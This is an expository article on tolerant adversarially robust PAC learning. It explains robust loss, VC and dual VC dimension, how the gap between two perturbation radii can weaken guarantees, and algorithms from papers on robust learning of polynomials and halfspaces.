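# Tolerant robust learning: being tested on small perturbations while competing with the best classifier under larger ones

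## What tolerant learning asks for and what the gap can cost

Tolerant robust learning is a framework in statistical learning theory for training classifiers whose inputs an adversary may change slightly. The learner is tested against one set of allowed changes, and its error is compared with that of the best classifier in a given class under a somewhat larger set. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023) introduced the framework in this form in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, partly because people rarely know exactly how large a "small" change is. The difference between the two sets is called the gap, or tolerance. It makes the learner's task easier, because the classifiers it competes with must withstand larger changes, but it can also make a guarantee much weaker than it looks.

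### Classifiers, classes and sample size

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. With two labels, it is a function h from an input space to {0, 1}. In an example from *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), the inputs are medical images, labelled 1 if they show a certain abnormality and 0 if they do not. Whoever sets up the problem chooses a class H of classifiers as the standard of comparison, such as all neural networks with one fixed architecture. A learner receives labelled examples (x, y), drawn independently from a distribution it does not know, and outputs a classifier.

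In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the output's error must be at most ε above the lowest error in H. This must hold with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the examples, whatever the distribution. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices for this.

In ordinary learning, without an adversary, sample complexity depends on the richness of H, which is usually measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters k points if, for each of the 2^k ways to label them, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. The VC dimension v is the largest k for which the class shatters some set of k points. For example, the threshold classifier h_t on the real line labels x as 1 if x ≤ t and 0 if x > t. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, so v = 1.

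The classical theorems show that on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice when some classifier in H has error zero, and (v + log(1/δ))/ε² without that assumption. Both bounds grow linearly with v.

Robust learning also involves the dual VC dimension v*, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. Any k classifiers from H give each point x a string of k labels. If all 2^k possible strings occur as x varies, the k classifiers are shattered in the dual sense, and v* is the largest k for which some k classifiers are shattered. Two thresholds s < t produce the strings 11, 01 and 00 as x moves from left to right, but never 10, so v* is also 1 for thresholds. In general, v* can be much larger than v, up to 2^(v+1) − 1. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, notes that some classes reach this value, while for halfspaces (classifiers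 that cut the space with a flat boundary) v* equals v.

### Perturbation sets and robust loss

An adversary enters the picture through a perturbation set U(x), the set of points to which it may move the input x at test time. For images a common choice lets every pixel value change by at most some small amount. The learner knows the sets but does not know which point in them the adversary will pick, so the theory plans for the worst one:

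robust loss of h on (x, y) = 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise.

A classifier that mislabels even one point in U(x) has robust loss 1 on that example, the same as if it had mislabeled every point. The robust error of h, written err(h, U) below, is its average robust loss over the data distribution. If U(x) contains only x, robust error is ordinary error.

The lowest robust error that H offers is the benchmark error, opt(U). (Strictly it is an infimum, since a class may approach a value without attaining it.) Robust PAC learning, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define it, requires

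err(output, U) ≤ opt(U) + ε

with probability at least 1−δ. There is no gap here: the same set U appears on both sides. In the realizable case some classifier in H has robust error zero, so opt(U) = 0 and the output must have error at most ε. In the agnostic case the theory assumes nothing of the kind.

Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) is the most direct way to pursue this goal. It picks a classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed copies of its training data, is a heuristic version of RERM. RERM is a proper learner, meaning its output always belongs to H. An improper learner may output any function. For example, it might output a majority vote of three linear classifiers, which is usually not linear itself because its boundary has corners.

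*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) describes an "almost proper" learner, which falls between proper and improper learners. The learner first finds a classifier in H and then smooths it slightly, for instance by giving each point x the majority label in a small neighbourhood W(x), called the smoothing set. The smoothed classifier is no longer in H, but its boundary has shifted only slightly.

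### The tolerant guarantee

Tolerant learning adds a reference perturbation set V(x), which contains the actual perturbation set U(x) for every x. The requirement becomes

err(output, U) ≤ opt(V) + ε,

again with probability at least 1−δ and for every distribution. The definition needs nothing more than one set inside another. To speak of a small gap one needs distances, and then the natural choice is a pair of balls: U(x) contains the points within distance r of x, and V(x) the points within distance (1+γ)r. The tolerance parameter γ is the relative size of the gap. With γ = 0.1 a learner that faces perturbations up to size r competes with classifiers that must withstand perturbations up to 1.1r.

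The learner's error is measured on the smaller set, U, and compared with the best classifier's error on the larger set, V. The learner need not be robust on V. Algorithms differ in how they use the sets during training. In the first algorithm of the 2023 paper, Ashtiani and colleagues replace each training input x with a random point from V(x). In the 2025 paper, Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM on all of V in one algorithm and on a finite grid of points inside V in another. For all of these algorithms, the adversary can choose only points in U(x) at test time.

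Often V(x) is exactly the set of points reachable from x by a step that U allows followed by a step that the smoothing set W allows. For example, if U allows steps of length at most r and W allows steps of length at most γr, the two steps together never lead further than (1+γ)r from x, so smoothing over a ball of radius γr keeps every point within the larger ball V(x).

Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, define γ as an added distance rather than a multiplicative factor. Their U(x) can have any shape, and V(x) consists of all points within distance γ of U(x). For balls of radius r, a relative gap of 0.1 is an absolute gap of 0.1r.

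Many of the bounds for tolerant learning also depend on the dimension of the space. A metric space has doubling dimension d if 2^d is the smallest number such that every ball can be covered by that many balls of half its radius. In Euclidean space this equals the usual dimension up to a constant factor, but it also applies to spaces that have distances and no coordinates.

### Why a larger set can only raise the benchmark

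The comparison with V is never harder for the learner than the comparison with U, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose h makes a robust error on (x, y) under U. Then some point z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y. Since V(x) contains U(x), the same z lies in V(x), so h makes a robust error under V as well. The robust loss on V is therefore at least the robust loss on U, for every classifier and every example, and taking averages preserves the inequality:

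err(h, U) ≤ err(h, V) for every h.

Now let h be a classifier in H whose error on V is opt(V), or arbitrarily close to it. Its error on U is no larger than its error on V, and opt(U) is at most the error on U of any classifier in H. So opt(U) ≤ opt(V).

If V contains U, a learner with err(output, U) ≤ opt(U) + ε also satisfies err(output, U) ≤ opt(V) + ε with the same number of examples. Every theorem without a gap is therefore also a tolerant theorem, including the 2026 results in which Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that sample complexity linear in v does not require a gap.

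A problem is tolerantly realizable if opt(V) = 0. By the inequality, this is a stronger condition than opt(U) = 0, and several theorems on tolerant learning hold only under it.

### Two points on a line

The implication does not run the other way, and a very small example is enough to see it. Let the inputs be real numbers and H the threshold classifiers. The distribution has two points: x = −1 with label 1 and x = +1 with label 0, each with probability 1/2. (Ashtiani and colleagues use the same two points with radius 1 to show how random perturbation can fail without a gap.)

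When r = 0.95, the adversary can move −1 anywhere from −1.95 to −0.05, and +1 anywhere from 0.05 to 1.95. These intervals are 0.1 apart. The threshold t = 0 labels every point in both correctly, so opt(U) = 0.

With a gap of γ = 0.1, the reference radius is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the two intervals become −2.045 to 0.045 and −0.045 to 2.045. Both contain 0. Any label a classifier gives to 0 is wrong for one of the two inputs, and the adversary can move that input to 0. So every function, in H or outside it, has robust error at least 1/2 on V. A threshold at 0.045 or further right gets the point −1 right and has robust error exactly 1/2, so opt(V) = 1/2. The threshold at 0, which was perfect on U, fails on both points under V and has robust error 1.

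So for this distribution, the tolerant guarantee allows the learner an error of 1/2 + ε on U, although H contains a classifier with error 0. A classifier that labels every input 1 meets the guarantee, and a learner could output it without looking at the data.

Even a sensible algorithm like RERM on V can output such a classifier. If −1 is more common than +1 in the training data, all thresholds with t ≥ 0.045 tie for the fewest robust errors on V, and RERM may return any of them. The error on U is 0 if it returns t = 0.045 and 1/2 if it returns t = 5.

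RERM on V is nevertheless a correct tolerant learner for thresholds. On the line, h_t has robust loss 1 on an example (x, 1) exactly when the right end of the ball around x lies beyond t, and on an example (x, 0) exactly when the left end lies at or before t. Robust training is therefore ordinary training after moving each input to one end of its ball. The class still has VC dimension 1, so the classical theorems apply, and the output's error on V comes within ε of opt(V). By the inequality above, its error on U is no larger. The converse therefore fails, because RERM on V satisfies the tolerant guarantee for every distribution but can still be wrong half the time on this one, where zero error was possible.

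The gap also didn't help in this case. RERM on U would have found a threshold inside the corridor once both points appeared in the sample, which has probability 99.8% with ten examples.

The theorems that assume tolerant realizability do not apply at r = 0.95 and γ = 0.1, because opt(V) is not zero. They therefore give no guarantee for this problem, even though it is realizable on U.

If H contains both constant classifiers, opt(V) is at most 1/2, so the jump in the example is the largest possible. This is because moving the input never changes a constant classifier's label, so its robust error is the same for every perturbation set, and the better of the two constants is wrong at most half the time. In the example, thresholds far to the left or right act as constants. The jump can be larger for a class without constants. If H contained only the threshold at 0, the benchmark error would go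 from 0 to 1, and the guarantee would hold for any classifier.

### When the cost is small

In the appendix to their 2025 paper Ashtiani and colleagues give the cost a name. They write ξ for the slack opt(V) − opt(U), so that the tolerant guarantee reads

err(output, U) ≤ opt(U) + ξ + ε.

More training data reduces the extra term ε but not the other, ξ, which depends only on the distribution, the class and the two perturbation sets. The 2025 paper describes ξ as a result of the user's own indifference between U and V. That is reasonable when ξ is small. But someone who does not care whether the radius is 0.95 or 1.045 may care a great deal whether the error is 0 or 1/2. In the two-point example, a user who treats the two radii as interchangeable has to accept an error of 1/2 as well as an error of 0.

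In that example the slack appears only in a narrow window:

| r | γ | Reference radius | opt(U) | opt(V) | Slack ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9975 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.045 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The two balls meet at radius 1. Enlarging them from r to (1+γ)r does harm only if r is below 1 and (1+γ)r is at least 1. For γ = 0.1, this means r between about 0.91 and 1. If r is below this range, even the enlarged balls stay apart. If r is above it, the original balls already overlap, and enlarging them does no further harm.

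Real data are not confined to two points, so a general bound is more useful. Let h be the best classifier in H on U. Its error on V exceeds its error on U by the probability of the examples that it labels correctly throughout U(x) but incorrectly somewhere in V(x). Since opt(V) is at most the error of h on V, the slack is at most this probability. For balls, these are the examples whose nearest point mislabelled by h is more than r but at most (1+γ)r away. The slack is therefore small when such examples have low probability.

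The slack is much smaller when the same problem is spread out. Let x be uniform on the interval from −10 to 10, with label 1 to the left of 0 and label 0 to the right. For any threshold near 0, the inputs on which the classifier is not robust form an interval of length 2r, so the benchmark error is 2r/20. This is 0.095 at r = 0.95 and 0.1045 at the reference radius of 1.045. The slack is therefore 0.0095, less than one percentage point, compared with 1/2 in the earlier example, which had the same r, γ and class.

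How r was chosen determines which of the two cases is closer to practice. If a designer sets r as high as the data allow, just below half the distance between the nearest inputs of different classes, the reference balls are likely to overlap, and how much the gap weakens the guarantee depends on how many inputs lie that close to the other class. If r is well below that limit, the gap may not weaken the guarantee at all. Ashtiani and colleagues mention work by Yang and others that found real-world data sets to be separable. This is encouraging, but separation helps only when it is wide compared with (1+γ)r and H contains a classifier that makes use of it.

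### A running example

Sample complexity bounds are hard to compare as formulas, so we set the VC dimension v = 10, the dimension d = 10 and the tolerance γ = 0.1. Leaving out constants, hidden logarithms, ε and δ, we get 10 for the classical bound for learning without an adversary. This number is only for comparison with other bounds and doesn't estimate how many examples are enough.

The dual VC dimension v* of a class with v = 10 can be as high as 2^11 − 1 = 2047, so a bound that contains v* may be hundreds of times larger than one that contains only v. The two perturbation sets can also differ greatly in volume even when their radii are close. In ten-dimensional Euclidean space, a ball of radius 1.1r has 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times the volume of a ball of radius r, so a random point of the reference set V(x) falls outside the actual set U(x) about 61% of the time.

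## 2019: why robust learning without a gap looked expensive

Before 2019, most theoretical work on robust learning relied on RERM and tried to prove that a classifier with few robust errors on the training data also makes few on new data. Work by Schmidt and others, cited by Montasser and colleagues, had already given reason to expect difficulty. It showed that robust error can rise much more between training data and new data than ordinary error does. Schmidt and others also described mixtures of two spherical Gaussians in d dimensions for which ordinary learning takes a constant number of examples and robust learning takes at least on the order of √d/log d.

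That result concerns particular distributions. In ordinary PAC learning, if v is finite, the same number of examples is enough for every distribution. Montasser and colleagues showed that this remains true with an adversary, for every choice of perturbation sets. But RERM and every other proper learner may fail to achieve this, and the number of examples that Montasser and colleagues proved sufficient could be exponential in v.

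### When robust training works

The usual justification for RERM is uniform convergence. With enough examples, the training error of every classifier in H is simultaneously close to its true error, so the classifier with the lowest training error is close to the best one. The number of examples needed depends on the robust loss class, which contains, for each h in H, the function that gives the robust loss of h on an example (x, y). This class shatters m examples if its functions produce all 2^m patterns of robust success and failure on them. If the VC dimension of the robust loss class is finite, RERM learns H with a number of examples proportional to that dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

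Without an adversary, this dimension is v. It stays moderate, at most of order v log(vk), when each perturbation set contains at most k points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a short proof by counting labelings. It uses Sauer's lemma, a standard result that a class of VC dimension v can label N points in at most (eN/v)^v ways when N is at least v. For v = 10 and N = 1000, this is about 2 × 10^24, a tiny fraction of the 2^1000 possible labelings.

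Suppose the robust loss class shatters m examples. Their perturbation sets contain at most km points in total. The labels that h gives to those points determine which of the m examples h gets robustly wrong, so H cannot produce more patterns of right and wrong than it produces labelings of the km points. Shattering takes all 2^m patterns, and therefore

2^m ≤ (ekm/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially in m and the right side only polynomially, so m is bounded. With v = 10 and k = 1000, the inequality fails once m reaches 154, so the robust loss class has VC dimension at most 153. With the same v and a million perturbations per input, the bound is 260.

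Montasser credits Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour with the corresponding learning guarantee that one call to RERM on about v log(k)/ε examples is enough in the realizable case. An earlier version of their work had a factor of k log k instead of log k.

Even the logarithm of k can be large. If images are 28 by 28 pixels and the adversary can move each pixel by up to 8 grey levels in either direction, each pixel has up to 17 possible values and each image has up to 17^784 perturbations. The same calculation with v = 10 then gives a limit of about 32,000, because log k grows in proportion to the number of pixels. When the perturbation sets are balls in Euclidean space, k is infinite and the argument gives no limit.

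### A simple class with a rich loss class

With infinite perturbation sets, the robust loss class can in fact be as rich as one likes while v stays at 1. Montasser and colleagues prove this with balls that do not overlap. The smallest interesting case has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both with label 1. Choose two further points p and p′ in the ball around x₁, and two points q and q′ in the ball around x₂. The class consists of four classifiers that label the whole space 1 except for the points in this table:

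| Classifier | Points it labels 0 | Robust loss on (x₁, 1) | Robust loss on (x₂, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | 0 | 0 |
| h₁₀ | p | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | q | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | p′ and q′ | 1 | 1 |

All four patterns of robust loss occur, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples. The class itself cannot shatter any two points. That would require one classifier that labels both points 0 and another that labels only the first one 0, but at most one of the four classifiers labels any given point 0.

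The same construction works for any number m of inputs. It uses 2^m classifiers, one for each pattern of robust successes and failures, and each has its own private point in every ball where it should fail. The VC dimension of the classifiers is still 1, but the VC dimension of the robust loss class is at least m. Each ball must contain 2^(m−1) private points, so k must be exponential in m, which is consistent with the bound for finite perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues conclude from this kind of construction that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k, whatever the VC dimension.

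### Why every proper learner fails

The usual proof for RERM fails when the loss class is rich, but learning may still be possible. Of the four classifiers above, a learner could always output h₀₀, which makes no mistakes. Montasser and colleagues therefore remove the classifiers that are too good.

Suppose the learner will get 100 training examples. The class consists of classifiers on 300 inputs that make robust errors on exactly 100 of them. The data distribution is uniform over a subset of 200 inputs, all with label 1. One classifier in the class makes its robust errors only on the other 100 inputs, so its robust error under this distribution is zero and the problem is realizable.

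The learner sees at most 100 different inputs. Any classifier it outputs from the class must fail on 100 of the 300, and it does best to place all these failures on inputs it has not seen. If it has seen 100 different inputs, 200 remain. Half of them can still occur at test time and half never will, but the learner cannot tell which from the sample. If the 200 inputs of the distribution were chosen at random, then on average 50 of the 100 failures would fall on inputs that can occur, giving an error of 50/200 = 1/4. Repeated examples only increase the error, since the learner then knows fewer of the inputs that can occur.

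Since the average over all such distributions is at least 1/4, at least one distribution gives an expected error of 1/4 or more. Because the error can never exceed 1, it must then be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The same argument works for every sample size m, with 3m inputs and failures on m of them.

RERM cannot distinguish the perfect classifier from many bad ones, because every classifier whose failures avoid the training inputs has a robust training error of zero. A better rule for breaking ties would not help, because the argument applies to any learner that outputs a member of the class.

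More data would help with this particular class, since after about 1200 examples, on average, the learner would have seen all 200 inputs and could pick the right classifier. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues place infinitely many such constructions side by side, one for each sample size, and combine their classifiers into one class. A classifier built for one group of inputs labels the inputs of every other group 0, so it is useless there. The VC dimension of the combined class is still at most 1. For any fixed number of examples, there is a group on which every proper learner given that many examples fails. Enough data would eventually reveal the answer for any single distribution, but PAC learning requires a finite number of examples that is enough for all distributions, and no such number exists here.

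People rarely use classifiers that differ only at isolated points. Montasser and colleagues left open whether such failures occur for specific neural network classes, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues later showed that RERM can also fail for bounded linear classifiers.

### Voting instead of choosing

The example also suggests a solution, which is to have any three different classifiers from the class on 300 inputs vote on every point. At most one of the three labels any given point 0, so the majority vote labels every point 1 and has robust error zero. The majority vote is not in the class, because every classifier in the class fails somewhere.

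Three voters are not enough in general. The learner of Montasser and colleagues finds a suitable vote for any class with finite v and any perturbation sets. In the realizable case, it starts with m training examples and a number n, of order v, large enough that n examples can give an ordinary error below 1/3. It runs RERM on every subset of n training examples. All the voters come from the resulting pool of classifiers, which is large but finite.

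The vote has to be right on every perturbation of every training example, so the learner replaces each example with all the points in its perturbation set, each carrying the example's label. A classifier that makes no ordinary errors on this inflated data set makes no robust errors on the original sample. The inflated set may be infinite, so no algorithm can go through it point by point. But if two points are labelled correctly by exactly the same classifiers in the pool, every vote treats them alike, and the learner can drop one of them. Sauer's lemma, applied with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged, uses the dual VC dimension v* to limit the number of different patterns to about (e²m/v)^(v·v*), so the learner needs to keep only finitely many points.

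The next step is boosting, which combines classifiers that are each only moderately accurate. It puts weights on the representatives, finds a classifier in the pool with weighted error below 1/3, raises the relative weight of the representatives that classifier gets wrong, and repeats. This works only if the pool contains such a classifier for every possible weighting.

By the classical theory, there is a set of at most n representatives such that every classifier in H that is right on all of them has weighted error below 1/3. Each representative is a perturbation of some training example. Running RERM on those training examples gives a classifier that is right on their whole perturbation sets, including the chosen representatives, so its weighted error is below 1/3. This classifier belongs to the pool because RERM was run on at most n training examples.

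After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of representatives, each representative is labeled correctly by at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers. Their majority vote therefore has zero robust error on the training sample.

### From a perfect training score to new data

A classifier can fit the training data perfectly and still do badly on new data, as we just saw with RERM. Montasser and colleagues use sample compression to extend the guarantee to new data. Their classifier is a vote of RERM outputs, each computed from n examples, so it can be reconstructed from those examples alone if we know which ones each voter used. If the vote depends on only s examples, the other m − s serve as a test set.

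For a fixed choice of s examples, a classifier with true robust error above ε gets all the others right with probability below (1−ε)^(m−s). There are at most m^s ways to choose the s examples in order. Adding up the probabilities of failure over all of them shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, a perfect score implies

robust error ≤ (s ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − s).

If 50 out of 10,000 examples determine the classifier, for instance, its robust error is at most 4.7% with 95% confidence. The argument only requires the loss to be 0 or 1, so the bound holds even for infinite perturbation sets and doesn't depend on how rich the robust loss class is.

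The size of s now matters. Straight after boosting, the number of voters is of order v·v* log(m/v). Each voter is trained on n examples, so s is of order v²·v*, up to a logarithmic factor. Montasser and colleagues reduce s by keeping only some of the voters. Uniform convergence also holds when classifiers and points swap roles and v* replaces v, so a random selection of order v* voters changes the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 on every input simultaneously. Because 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the smaller vote still gives every representative the right label.

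The final classifier thus combines of order v* voters with of order v examples behind each, and the number of examples that suffices is of order

(v·v*/ε) log(v·v*/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ).

In the running example, with v = 10 and v* at its largest possible value of 2047, the leading factor is 10 × 2047 = 20,470, compared with 10 for learning without an adversary. Without the thinning, it would have been 204,700. For a class with v* = v, as for halfspaces, the leading factor with thinning is 100, so the bound is alarming only for classes whose dual dimension is much larger than v.

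The agnostic case reduces to the realizable one. The learner runs RERM on the whole sample to find the largest subset on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors, then boosts on that subset. The bound has the same factor v·v*, but 1/ε² replaces 1/ε and there are additional logarithmic factors.

Computation is a much greater obstacle than data. The algorithm calls RERM on the order of m^v times. For v = 10 and m = 1000 examples, that is 10^30 calls. The boosting step takes time and memory of order m^(v·v*). Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that their learner might not be practical and suggested that practitioners consider bagging and other ways of combining classifiers.

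### What remained unknown

The 2019 paper did not show that robust learning needs v·v* examples. A bound that covers all perturbation sets also covers ordinary learning, so it cannot be lower than order v/ε. For the running example, the correct figure was somewhere between 10 and 20,470.

The uncertainty was even greater for particular perturbation sets, because the VC dimension v can be a poor measure of how hard the problem is. Suppose H contains all functions on an infinite space and the adversary can move any input anywhere. Then v is infinite. But a classifier that outputs both labels fails on every example, so the learner only has to compete with the two constant classifiers, and in the realizable case one example shows which of them is right.

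Montasser and colleagues also proved a lower bound that takes the perturbation sets into account. It uses pairs of inputs, one with label 1 and the other with label 0, whose perturbation sets share a point. For every way of choosing one input from each pair, some classifier in H must correctly label the entire perturbation sets of all the chosen inputs. A learner that hasn't seen an example from a pair can only guess the label of the shared point. They call the largest possible number of such pairs the robust shattering dimension. This dimension is at most v, and any learner needs at least on the order of the dimension divided by ε examples. They did not know whether a finite robust shattering dimension was also enough for learning.

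The factor v* might have been necessary for robust learning, or it might only have reflected the method of proof. It comes from the number of voters, since the compression argument counts the examples used to produce each one. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a new analysis of the same learner, or a different improper learner, could reduce the bound to linear in v. They also saw a link to Floyd and Warmuth's old open problem of whether every class of VC dimension v has a compression scheme that keeps only about v examples. Bounds for ordinary learning don't depend on the answer because uniform convergence holds there.

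*Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) still described the distance between the upper and lower bounds as potentially infinite. It gave an optimal learner for each combination of class and perturbation sets, based on a new complexity measure. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, that work also conjectured that this measure is at most of order v. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) repeated the 2019 guarantee, whose sample complexity is sometimes exponential. The dependence on v* was not proved removable until 2026, and most of the work on tolerant learning dates from between the 2019 guarantee and that proof.

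## 2019 to 2020: gaps introduced to make robust classifiers computable and checkable

Researchers first introduced gaps between two perturbation radii in 2019 and 2020 to reduce computing time and the number of queries needed to check a finished classifier, for reasons unrelated to the factor v*. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, note that robust learning of halfspaces takes essentially as many examples as ordinary learning, even in the agnostic case. But even with enough examples, known hardness results rule out a fast proper algorithm for the agnostic case without a gap.

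Below, R stands for the reference radius (1+γ)r.

### Polynomial classifiers

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, studied classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial. Degree 1 gives halfspaces, and degree 2 also gives curved boundaries such as ellipses. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount, so the perturbation sets are balls in the maximum norm. Awasthi and colleagues ask for a proper learner that runs in polynomial time in the tolerantly realizable case, where some classifier in the class has robust error zero at R. The ratio R/r measures how much tolerance the learner is given in exchange for running in polynomial time.

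The difficulty starts with checking a single input. The polynomial p(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 has value 1.5 at the point (1, 0.5). To make the value negative, the adversary lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the full radius r. This reduces the value by 5r, so an attack exists once r exceeds 0.3. The check is easy in any dimension because the adversary can choose each coordinate separately.

In a degree-2 polynomial, products such as x₁x₂ make the best choice for one coordinate depend on the others. The check then becomes as hard as quadratic programming, the problem of choosing d signs x_i to maximize a sum of terms a_ij·x_i·x_j. The best polynomial-time algorithms that Awasthi and colleagues cite can fall short of the maximum by a factor of order log d.

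Such algorithms return solutions that satisfy the constraints but have a lower value than the optimum. That does not help here, because a perturbation that only brings the polynomial close to changing sign is not an attack. Awasthi and colleagues instead require the full value and allow the solution to lie outside the ball of radius r. Their algorithm for degree 2 either finds an attack within a radius of order √(log d)·r or proves that none exists within r. The square root appears because a quadratic expression grows with the square of the radius.

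The algorithm first replaces each unknown change z_i with a vector u_i of length at most r, and the constant 1 with a unit vector u₀. Products of numbers become inner products of vectors, and semidefinite programming can maximize the resulting expression efficiently. Every actual perturbation corresponds to a choice of vectors (u_i = z_i·u₀), so the maximum over vectors is at least as large as the maximum over actual perturbations. If this maximum over vectors is too small to change the sign, the input is safe at r.

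Otherwise the algorithm turns the vectors back into numbers. It sets z_i to the inner product of u_i and u₀, plus the inner product of a random Gaussian vector with the part of u_i orthogonal to u₀. On average, z_i·z_j equals the inner product of u_i and u_j, so the polynomial's average value equals the maximum over vectors. Each random draw reaches at least this average with a probability that does not shrink as d grows, and the algorithm repeats the draw until one does.

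This randomness makes larger perturbations possible. Each z_i is a number of size at most r plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most r, and the largest of d such noise terms is of order √(log d)·r. For an image with 784 pixels, all the noise terms stay below 4r in at least 95% of draws, so the perturbation may reach a distance of 5r. A ratio of 5 means γ = 4, which is far larger than γ = 0.1.

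Awasthi and colleagues go from checking to learning by using the fact that a polynomial's value at a fixed point is linear in its coefficients. Requiring the polynomial to label a given perturbed example correctly is therefore a linear constraint on those coefficients. There are infinitely many such constraints, but the ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, only needs a procedure that finds one violated constraint for each polynomial it tries.

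The attack algorithm, run at radius r, is such a procedure. Any attack it finds lies within R. The theory assumes a perfect classifier that is correct everywhere within R, so the constraint added for that attack cannot exclude it. If the algorithm finds no attack on any training example, the learner ends with a polynomial that has zero robust training error at r, although some of its constraints came from points further away.

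The number of examples is of order v/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where v is of order d² for degree 2. The gap does not appear in this bound. For degree 1 the check is exact, so R = r and the theorem has no gap.

A fast, proper learner for degree-2 classifiers needs some gap. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed if R/r grows more slowly than a certain power of log d. If there is no gap, and assuming NP ≠ RP (roughly, that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP), no fast proper learner can guarantee a robust error below 1/4, even when a perfect classifier exists. Without an adversary, a learner can fit degree-2 classifiers in polynomial time.

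To prove this result, Awasthi and colleagues add on the order of d² labelled points that force every correct degree-2 polynomial to be close to the one that is hard to check. Without these points, a learner could avoid that polynomial by choosing a different one. The result does not rule out an improper learner, which need not output a degree-2 polynomial.

Awasthi and colleagues also tried the method on neural networks with one hidden layer, for which they had no comparable guarantee. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The new attack succeeded on 244 of 800 images where a standard gradient-based attack had failed. To keep the rounded perturbations within 0.3, they solved the vector problem at a radius of 0.021, about 14 times smaller. Each solution took 200 seconds on average on a desktop computer.

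### Halfspaces with noise

Learning is much harder when no halfspace is perfect, because the learner must decide which training examples to give up on. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) approached this problem through margins, which are much older than the theory of adversarial examples. A halfspace through the origin labels x by the sign of the inner product w·x. In the Euclidean norm, with w scaled to length 1, moving x by a distance R changes w·x by at most R. The halfspace is therefore robust on an example exactly when w·x has the right sign and |w·x| > R, ignoring ties. The same holds for other norms if w is measured in the dual norm.

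The guarantees in both papers have the form

err(output, U) ≤ (1 + a)·opt(V) + ε.

This is weaker than the tolerant guarantee because, in addition to the gap, the learner's error may be up to 1 + a times the benchmark error, plus ε. If the benchmark error is 5% and a = 0.1, the allowed error is 5.5% plus ε. The inputs lie in the unit ball, so R is between 0 and 1.

| Result | Norm | Radius for the benchmark | Radius for the output | Running time |
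|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, main theorem | Euclidean | R | 0 | poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/R²) |
| 2019, extension in a remark | Euclidean | R | 0.99R | As above, with larger constants |
| 2020 | p-norm, fixed p ≥ 2 | R | 0.9R | poly(d/ε)·2^O(1/R²) |
| 2020 | Maximum | R | 0.9R | poly(1/ε)·d^O(1/R²) |

Here a is 0.01 for the 2019 results and 0.1 for the 2020 results. O leaves out constants, and Õ also leaves out logarithmic factors.

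The main theorem of 2019 bounds only the ordinary error of the output, so it doesn't guarantee robustness. It uses on the order of 1/(ε²R²) examples, which was already known to be optimal. Its only advantage is running time, since minimizing the number of margin errors on the training data would achieve the same with a = 0 if running time did not matter. The best earlier proper algorithm took time (1/ε)^Õ(1/R²). With R = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponents, this is 100^16 = 10^32, while the corresponding factor in the new algorithm's running time is 2^16 ≈ 65,000.

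Running time is still exponential in 1/R even with the largest possible gap. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which states that the satisfiability problem 3SAT has no subexponential algorithm, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that a proper learner with any constant factor 1 + a needs time 2^((1/R)^2), up to lower-order terms in the exponent. This holds even if the output only needs low ordinary error. Improper learners can reduce the exponent to about 1/R, whatever the gap, but the known ones need a number of examples that is also exponential in 1/R.

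### How the gap shortens the search

The 2020 algorithm is simpler and shows where the gap enters. It relies on an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates its halfspace. Let r = (1−ν)R, so ν = 0.1 corresponds to γ ≈ 0.11. If some halfspace is robust at R on every example in the sequence, the learner fails to be robust at r on at most M examples, where M is of order p/(ν²R²) for a p-norm and (log d)/(ν²R²) for the maximum norm.

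Noisy data break this guarantee, because the best halfspace is itself wrong on some training examples, and feeding these bad examples to the online learner can lead it astray. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore guesses which examples are good:

1. Run the online learner on a list of examples, which is empty at first.
2. Collect all training examples on which the resulting halfspace is not robust at r. If there are none, return the halfspace.
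3. Otherwise toss a coin. On heads, return the halfspace. On tails, add a random example from the collection to the list and start again, for at most M + 1 rounds.

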